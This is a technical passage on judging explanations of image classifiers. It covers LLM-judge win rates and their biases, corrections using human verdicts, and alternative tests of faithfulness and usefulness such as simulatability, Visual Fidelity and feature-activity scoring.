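It seems natural that if method A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. Win rates don't have to work this way, even if the judge is perfectly consistent about every photograph. In this invented example, a judge ranks three explanations of bird photographs, and each type of photograph makes up a third of the collection:

| Photographs | Best | Second | Worst |
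|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | Concept list | Paragraph | If-then rules |
| Distant birds | Paragraph | If-then rules | Concept list |
| Partly hidden birds | If-then rules | Concept list | Paragraph |

The concept list beats the paragraph on close-ups and partly hidden birds, which make up 67% of the photographs. The paragraph beats the rules, and the rules beat the concept list, also on 67% each. Each method's inventor could therefore report a 67% win rate by choosing the right rival, and nobody could say which method is best overall.

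Judges can also contradict themselves on a single item by preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when a judge gives most weight to detail in one pair and to accuracy in the next. Xu and colleagues measured how often it occurred with four sets of three chatbots, running every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23% in all four sets, close to the 25% expected from deciding each pair by coin toss.

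*ELSPR* (2025), which tries to remove such contradictions from the data used to train judges, describes them as a severe threat to reliability. The problem looks milder in the overall win rates from the chatbot study. Xu and colleagues found no complete circle among the 20 chatbots when each pair ran in both orders, and only rare ones when the order was random. They also found smaller inconsistencies. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Consistent results would have given GPT-4-Turbo the same 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 72%.

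Position bias caused part of the inconsistency, since it was more common on instructions where the order changed a verdict. Changing the prompt helped little. A checklist of criteria reduced the contradictions slightly, while step-by-step reasoning made the judge less sensitive to order but made its preferences circular more often. Allowing ties made both problems worse, although ties otherwise give useful information.

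The more reliable remedy is a round robin, which compares every method with every other and uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into one score per method. With a correction for answer length, the round robin's rank correlation with users' votes in Chatbot Arena was 96.4%, up from 95.0% for comparisons against one fixed chatbot. For MM-CBM, this would also mean comparing LLaVA's explanations with Llama's, using a judge that wrote neither.

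### Correcting a win rate with human verdicts

If people judge a sample of the same pairs, a researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Lee and colleagues do this by solving the earlier equation for *θ*:

*θ* = (win rate + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose that people had judged 200 of the pairs of explanations from MM-CBM and Llama. They preferred MM-CBM's in 120, and LLaVA, as judge, agreed on 108 of these, so *q*₁ is 0.90. They preferred Llama's in 80, and LLaVA agreed on 56, so *q*₀ is 0.70. The corrected win rate is

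(0.658 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.358 ÷ 0.60, or about 60%

The correction has its own margin of error, because 200 verdicts give only rough values of *q*₁ and *q*₀. If *m*₁ is the number of pairs in which people preferred MM-CBM and *m*₀ the number in which they preferred the rival, the standard error is approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

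where *p* is the judge's win rate from *n* pairs. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for limited samples. In this example the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 69%, nearly seven times as wide as the one from sampling error alone. The last step divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, so a judge close to guessing makes the interval enormous.

The 200 human verdicts alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected one. People preferred MM-CBM in 60% of them, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, compared with about 9 for the corrected estimate. This isn't specific to the invented numbers. Lee and colleagues' formula for a judge with equal error rates implies that the judge must agree with people on at least 85% of pairs before the correction can be more precise than using the same human verdicts directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini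 was on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions for chatbots.

The basic form of *prediction-powered inference* gives a more precise estimate from the same data if the 200 pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. It takes the judge's overall win rate, adds the human win rate on the sample, and subtracts the judge's win rate on the sample. Here the judge chose MM-CBM in 132 of the 200 pairs, or 66%, so the estimate is 65.8 + (60 − 66), or about 60%, with a margin of roughly 6 points. The method fails if the sample has a different mix of winners from the full set, for instance because the researcher chose the pairs that looked most interesting. Lee and colleagues' estimator remains valid in that case if the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets.

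That condition limits how far researchers can reuse human verdicts. Error rates for LLaVA judging MM-CBM against Llama don't apply to Llama judging MM-CBM against LLaVA, so the MM-CBM study would need a separate human sample for each rival. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style can also change the error rates, and suggest estimating them separately for short and long texts. If the judge can declare ties, researchers have to estimate six error rates instead of two.

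They tested their correction on win rates for six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each trial, they used human votes on a random 10% of the pairs to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals, which were 18 to 27 points wide, contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. In simulations with *q*₀ = 0.7 and *q*₁ = 0.9, ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong number. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) uses a similar correction but pools several judges and can include prior knowledge of their accuracy.

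All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. This is a strong assumption for explanations, since two of the annotators in CBX-Bench agreed only about half the time. The corrected figure estimates what a particular group of people would choose under a particular rule for settling disagreements, and a paper should state both the group and the rule.

### What to report beside a win rate

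The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a win rate and what the MM-CBM paper gives for its comparison with VLMs:

| What to report | What it is for | In the MM-CBM paper |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of wins, losses and ties | Working out an interval | Wins and totals |
| How the photographs were chosen | Checking whether comparisons are independent | The source, ImageNet |
| Judge's name and version, and the full prompt | Repeating the comparison | Model names and the question |
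| Win rate in each order | Estimating position bias | Not reported |
| Results from several judges and wordings | Showing variation that the interval leaves out | One judge per rival, one wording |
| Each method's average score, or how often both explanations are bad | Showing the size of the difference and the overall level | Not reported |
| Results against several rivals from the same judge | Comparing the rivals | Two rivals, each with a different judge |
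| Human verdicts on a random sample, with *q*₁ and *q*₀ | Correcting the win rate | Not reported |

van der Ben and colleagues propose a similar checklist for descriptions of features, and ask for at least one measure of how much the results change when the evaluation is repeated. They recommend starting with new random draws of examples, which are the cheapest thing to vary. For a pairwise judge, the reverse order is just as easy to run. Reversing a random 1,000 of the 5,000 pairs would estimate the effect of position to within about 4 points.

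Human verdicts cost more, but 200 for each of the two rivals would be only 400 in total. A paper should report the win rate from these human verdicts alone as well as the corrected win rate, because the human-only rate may be more precise when the judge is weak.

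## Pairwise preference compared with tests of truth and usefulness

Correcting a win rate with human verdicts can at best show which explanations people would prefer, not whether those explanations are true of the classifier. Neither the people nor the judge saw anything of the classifier except its label, so they couldn't tell from the photograph whether the woodpecker's red head affected the prediction.

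### Swapping the classifier

Suppose two classifiers give the same labels to 1,000 bird photographs, but the first recognises birds by their plumage and the second by their surroundings, such as the bark behind a woodpecker. For each photograph, a VLM explains the first classifier's label with a paragraph about the plumage, and a judge prefers this paragraph to a rival explanation in 800 cases. If the second classifier replaces the first, the judge's prompts stay the same, so it again prefers the VLM's paragraph in about 800 cases. But the paragraphs, which were a fair account of the first classifier, describe nothing that the second one uses.

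The verdict is a function *J*(*x*, *y*, *e*₁, *e*₂) of the photograph, the label and the two explanations. Faithfulness is a function *F*(*M*, *x*, *e*) of the classifier, the photograph and one explanation. Since *J* doesn't depend on *M*, changing the classifier can't change the verdict unless the label or the explanations change too. This is also true for a stronger judge, a panel, a larger sample, or human judges who see the same material.

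Many methods do base their explanations on the network, so a different network might change their win rates, but the change could be in the wrong direction. MM-CBM, for example, takes its concept list from its own activations, so a different network would produce a different list. For the classifier that uses surroundings, an accurate method would report "rough bark" and would probably lose to a paragraph about the red head. The judge would penalize the classifier's odd reasons even though the method reported them correctly.

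Real classifiers seem to differ in this way. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, describe a method called TEXTER. It finds the internal units that contributed most to a prediction, generates a synthetic picture that strongly activates them, and picks the phrases that best match that picture. They applied it to five classifiers that had all labelled the same photograph "goldfish". For two, the phrases concerned colour, such as "bright orange coloration", while for another they included "glass aquarium". If TEXTER is right about all of them, the aquarium is a good explanation of that classifier's prediction even though it is a poor reason for the label.

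### Concept names on a random layer

In a CBM, the weak point is the names of the concepts. Shi and colleagues' warning that a random concept layer can support accurate predictions is easy to see in a small example. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two numbers inside the network, and suppose that *h*₁ alone is enough to recognise a red-headed woodpecker. A concept layer with arbitrary weights computes

"white wing patch" = *h*₁ + *h*₂

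"long beak" = *h*₁ − *h*₂

If the final layer gives each concept a weight of ½, the class score is *h*₁. The CBM is then exactly as accurate as a classifier that uses *h*₁ directly, and both concepts can appear in its explanation, although neither concept's score has anything to do with wings or beaks. With more internal numbers, the final layer can still almost always undo the random mixing, provided there are at least as many concepts as internal numbers.

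A judge would probably detect a completely random layer, because the lists would often name things that aren't in the photograph. But it would miss a score that fits the photograph for the wrong reason, as with the wing concepts that Saralajew and colleagues traced to the bird's head.

### Showing the judge evidence from the classifier

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) used a VLM to judge explanations of classifiers, and gave it some evidence about those classifiers. Each classifier takes an image with text and predicts, for example, whether a meme is offensive. A small language model writes the explanation, starting from the classifier's internal representation of the input. They trained three versions of this language model. The basic version learned only to imitate reference explanations. The copying version also learned to match the classifier's answers.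 The full version, called CAuSE, learned to do both and to react as the classifier does when some internal values are replaced.

For each test item, LIME estimated which words and image regions had most influenced the classifier. The judge saw the input, the label, LIME's results and the three explanations, and ranked the explanations by how well they reflected the label and LIME's results. First place earned 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and tied explanations shared the points.

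This partly answers the swapped-classifier argument. A different classifier would give different LIME results, so the verdict could change even if the texts didn't. However, the judge now measures agreement with LIME. If LIME highlights the wrong region, an explanation that mentions this region gains points, and a method built on LIME would have an unfair advantage.

LIME also leaves the judge a lot to interpret. In one example it highlighted a girl's hands, and the winning explanation mentioned that she was playing. The highlighting would fit an explanation about her gloves or her skin just as well. A researcher could check how much the judge relies on the evidence by giving it the LIME results for a different item. If most verdicts stayed the same, the judge would be judging explanations by their plausibility.

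### Do preference and faithfulness give the same ranking?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also tested the same three versions for faithfulness without a judge. They altered the classifier's internal representation of an item until its label changed, gave the altered representation to the explainer, and checked whether the explainer's label changed in the same way. The final score combines the match between the labels with the share of items on which the explainer still produced a usable answer. For the classifier used in the judge's ranking, called VisualBERT, the results were:

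| Task | Measure | Basic | Copying | CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive memes | Judge's points | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| | Faithfulness | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| Does the image support the sentence? | Judge's points | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| | Faithfulness | 59.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| Questions about images | Judge's points | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| | Faithfulness | 11.4 | 9.9 | 40.2 |

The judge preferred CAuSE on all three tasks, and CAuSE also scored highest on the faithfulness test on two of them. On the third, matching sentences to images, the judge ranked the most faithful version last. Across the three tasks, the judge and the faithfulness test ranked six of the nine pairs of versions in the same order.

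That disagreement depends on how the test treats failures. The copying version produced a usable answer for 74.5% of the altered items in the sentence task, compared with 59.1% for CAuSE. If only the match between labels counts, the scores are 69.2, 64.1 and 69.4, matching the judge's order, and agreement rises to eight pairs out of nine. The comparison is also small, covering three versions of one method and one classifier. The judge's averages should add up to 3 on every task because each item has 3 points to distribute, but on two tasks they add up to only 2.78 and 2.73, so some items seem to be missing.

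The faithfulness test also has a gap, because it compares the explainer's label with the classifier's but doesn't check the stated reason. Another of Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' classifiers answered yes when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The basic version's explanation mentioned the sky and the clouds, while CAuSE's was "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that this exposes a shortcut in the classifier. It may well, but CAuSE's agreement with the classifier's label doesn't prove it.

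TEXTER offers a second comparison, though without a VLM judge. Yamauchi and colleagues compared it with an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, which chooses from the same phrases but matches them to the original photograph instead of the synthetic picture. They measured how well the chosen phrases fitted each kind of picture. They also located the image region that each phrase referred to, and recorded the classifier's score for the class as they gradually revealed or removed the regions. These are the results for one classifier, ResNet-50:

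| Test | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the original photograph (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Fit to the synthetic picture (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Class score as regions are revealed (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Class score as regions are removed (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

For all five classifiers, Text-To-Concept scored best on fit to the photograph and TEXTER scored best on the other three tests. A judge without access to the classifier can assess only fit to the photograph, so it might well prefer Text-To-Concept. But Text-To-Concept's phrases did no better than random ones at identifying regions important for ResNet-50's predictions.

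The differences are small. The tests of fit used ImageNet, while the region tests used a different collection, whose photographs often contain several objects. Testing fit to the synthetic picture also favours TEXTER, because it made the picture. The region tests are fairer, but they can't separate two phrases that refer to the same place, such as Yamauchi and colleagues' example of a cat's body and its striped pattern.

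### Predicting the model's next answer

Simulatability tests replace the question "which explanation is better?" with a task. An observer tries to predict the model's answer to a new input, once without an explanation and once with one. The explanation's value is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran this test on language models that answer questions about a passage of text. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, then predicted the model's answer to the second question. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, the gains in percentage points were:

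| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

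The rewritten evidence reads better than the template, and a judge might prefer it, but it helped the observer far less than the plain quoted sentence.

Hong and Roth also ran what amounts to a swapped-model control, in which they gave the observer Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models' answers. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when the observer predicted Llama's own answers. So about three-quarters of the gain for Llama seems to come from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers, and only about 6 points from information about Llama. Without this control, researchers running a simulatability study can conclude that an explanation reveals a model's habits when it has mostly helped the observer find the right answer.

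The gain also depends on the observer and the questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), observers predicted a model's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question. Explanations raised a weaker observer's accuracy by about 31 points on average but a stronger one's by only about 15, because the stronger observer already predicted well without them. People also predicted better with explanations.

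In that study, reasons written after the answer helped slightly more than reasoning written before it, but in the passage study they helped far less. The follow-up questions may account for the difference, because a reason for one answer is much more informative about a variation of the same question than about a different question about the same passage.

Neither study used images, but the same test could easily be applied to them. An observer could read an explanation of the woodpecker prediction and then predict the classifier's label for a woodpecker in flight, or for the same tree trunk with another bird on it. Ordinary photographs would be a poor choice. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, an observer who knows birds can predict its labels almost perfectly by naming the species, so an explanation could improve those predictions only slightly. The control would be an explanation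 of a different classifier's decision on the same photograph.

### Checking the details and the alternatives

A user who can't see the image must instead decide whether to believe a VLM's answer to a question about it. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores to help such users when the VLM also explains its answer.

*Visual Fidelity* measures whether an explanation's details match the image. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the bird's head red?", and a VLM answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

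*Contrastiveness* measures whether the explanation favours the given answer over the alternatives. A program hides the answers wherever the explanation mentions them, and another model estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each possible answer:

Contrastiveness = probability for the given answer ÷ sum of the probabilities for all possible answers

In one example, a VLM wrongly answered "noon" when asked what time of day a photograph showed. Its explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98 ÷ 1.71, or 0.57. Visual Fidelity was 0.50 because half the details failed the check.

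He and colleagues tested the scores on three VLMs and three sets of questions by subtracting the average score for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The difference was 0.106 for Visual Fidelity, 0.119 for Contrastiveness and 0.161 for their product. It was 0.004 for an older score of how much new information an explanation adds, and 0.011 for another of how well an explanation fits common sense. So by these older measures, explanations of wrong answers were about as informative and plausible as explanations of right ones. But on GPT-4o's answers to questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the product of the two new scores was lower for right answers than for wrong ones.

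In a user study, participants who could not see the image judged whether the VLM's answer was correct. Showing the combined score next to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points.

This is good evidence of usefulness, which a win rate alone doesn't provide. Neither score is evidence of faithfulness, because both would stay the same if another model had given the same answer and text. Visual Fidelity also depends on which VLM checks the details. The default checker was GPT-4o, which was also one of the three explainers and so checked some of its own explanations, although He and colleagues also tried other checkers.

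A faithful explanation can get a low Visual Fidelity score. If a CBM wrongly detects yellow feet behind the trunk and uses them in its prediction, an explanation that lists "yellow feet" misdescribes the photograph but correctly shows an engineer what went wrong.

### Predicting when a feature is active

For descriptions of features, researchers can test the text against the network itself. The sparse autoencoders that van der Ben and colleagues compared took their features from language models, but researchers also train them on vision models. If *e* is the activity at one patch of an image, the autoencoder turns it into a longer list of numbers, *z*, and then reconstructs it as *ê*:

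*z* = *σ*(*W*(*e* − *b*) + *a*) and *ê* = *Dz* + *b*

where *σ* sets many of the numbers to zero, and training makes *ê* as close as possible to *e*. Each position in *z* is a feature, and ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as branches or water.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a predictive score from language models to these features. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a VLM caption every square. A language model read the captions and a feature's activity in each square for five images on which the feature was strongly active, then proposed a description of the feature. A language model then used this description to predict the activity in every square of ten new images from their captions. Five of these images had strong activity and five were chosen at random. The score is the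 correlation between predicted and actual activity.

Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. In a survey on two features, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's at 0.62, but this estimate is based on only 14 images and has a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87. When the researchers shuffled the captions for one autoencoder, its score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions said.

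A predictive score can still be high for the wrong reason. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of text features in the language model GPT-2. In these tests, a scorer reads a description and a short text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. The texts with real activity were usually cut so that the most active word was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, regardless of the description, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of item. The language models that had scored the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

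A rule that only counted the marks did almost as well, though Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code because the stored tests don't include them. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a description is good. The results don't prove that the language models used such shortcuts, and the models rarely followed the middle-word rule in the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Chen recommends reporting the best score possible without the description and repeating the test with shuffled descriptions. On text cut at random places, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

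The vision score may have a related weakness, because it mixes images with strong activity and random ones. Chen shows that a predictor which knows only the average activity of each item, and nothing about where in the item it occurs, scores

√(variance between items ÷ total variance)

Suppose a feature's activity averages 4 on each of the five strong images, with a standard deviation of 3 across the squares, and is 0 everywhere on the random ones. The variance between images is 4 and the average variance within them is 4.5, so a predictor that gave every square its image's average would score √(4 ÷ 8.5), or 0.69. A vague description such as "birds" could therefore score well on a feature for red heads just by separating photographs of birds from the rest.

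In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in a single attribute, for example a bird whose belly is plain in one picture and striped in the other. They first find the features that best match human labels for each attribute, then check whether changing the belly from plain to striped switches the "plain belly" features off and the "striped belly" features on.

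They also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, which have random weights, and report that only their own measures, among those they evaluated, reliably told the two apart. A random concept layer calls for this kind of check. If an edit removed the white patch from a woodpecker's wing and left its head alone, a genuine "white wing patch" score would fall, but one computed from the head would not. Klotz and colleagues mention SUB, a set of bird pictures with swapped attributes that other researchers designed for CBMs.

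### Giving people a task

Researchers can also test whether people understand an explanation instead of asking whether they like it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), 377 participants gave about 13,400 responses on features from six vision models. For each feature, they saw a synthetic picture that strongly activates it and nine photographs with heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence.

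The score for a click depends on how active the feature was at that point. If *p* is the share of the photograph with lower activity than the clicked point, and *m* is the share with lower activity than the average, a click above the average scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

For example, if *m* is 0.70 and *p* is 0.94, the score is 0.9. A click where activity is exactly average scores 0.5 for every feature, whether the feature's activity is concentrated or spread out.

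On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical score was 86 for a standard model trained to classify images and 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose model. Yet participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.61 for the standard model. If Colin and colleagues had only asked people which features they understood best, DINOv2 might have ranked first. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on people's impressions, but confidence varied too little across the six models to prove that such impressions are always misleading.

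Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see examples of a feature's activity and choose which of two new images activates it. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, participants should have been right about 50% of the time, as if guessing. They were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. Earlier researchers, using normal examples, had found 83% for the first model and 80% for the second, which made the first seem slightly easier to understand. Measured from the new baselines, the order reverses, with a gain of 23 points for the first model and about 26 for the second.

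The clicking test avoids this shortcut because it has no second image. It still depends on a heatmap method to decide where a feature was active, much as the judge in the CAuSE study depended on LIME. Colin and colleagues therefore rescored the clicks with a second heatmap method, and the models ranked in broadly the same order.

### The case for preference

Preference is still reasonable to measure, because explanations are for readers, and a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody can follow is useless to them. Someone using a birdwatching app may want to learn how to tell a red-headed woodpecker from other species, and may not care how the app's classifier works. For that purpose, birdwatchers' preferences are a sensible target, and a VLM judge is a reasonable substitute to the extent that it agrees with them.

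The alternatives to pairwise preference also have faults. Simulatability scores depend on the observer and the follow-up questions, predictive scores can reward a rule that ignores the description, and the faithfulness ranking in the CAuSE study changed depending on how unusable answers were treated. Yamauchi and colleagues say that textual explanations still lack robust, widely accepted tests of faithfulness. A researcher who replaced a win rate with one of these scores could be just as wrong and might trust the result more.

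But the defence covers only claims about readers, not claims about what a classifier relies on. Even readers can like an explanation without benefiting from it, as the confidence ratings for DINOv2 suggest. A paper can reasonably claim that people or judges prefer its explanations, but calling them more interpretable on that evidence alone conflates several claims.

### Which claims each test can support

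The last column of this table applies the swapped-classifier argument. It shows whether the result could change if a different model had chosen the same label, with the explanation unchanged.

| Test | What it compares the explanation with | What a good result supports | Could a swap change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | The photograph and the judge's taste | This judge prefers the explanation | No |
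| Preference with LIME results | LIME's estimate of what mattered | The explanation agrees with LIME, as the judge reads it | Yes |
| Visual Fidelity | The photograph | The details are in the picture | No |
| Contrastiveness | The other possible answers | The text favours this answer over the others | No |
| Simulatability | The model's answers to new inputs | The explanation helps this observer predict the model | Yes |
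| Predictive scoring | A feature's activity | The description fits when the feature is active | Yes |
| Changing one attribute | A feature's response to the change | The feature responds to the named thing | Yes |
| Clicking on a new photograph | A heatmap of a feature's activity | People can learn where the feature is active | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column is necessary but not enough for evidence of faithfulness, because a description can fit a feature perfectly even if the feature had no effect on the prediction.

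In a concept bottleneck model, each concept's effect on the prediction is known exactly, so only the concept names need testing, and changing one attribute at a time tests them directly. A paragraph that a VLM writes about a separate classifier has no built-in connection to that classifier's predictions. The most direct test is whether observers who read the paragraph predict the classifier's answers better than observers who read a paragraph about a different classifier.
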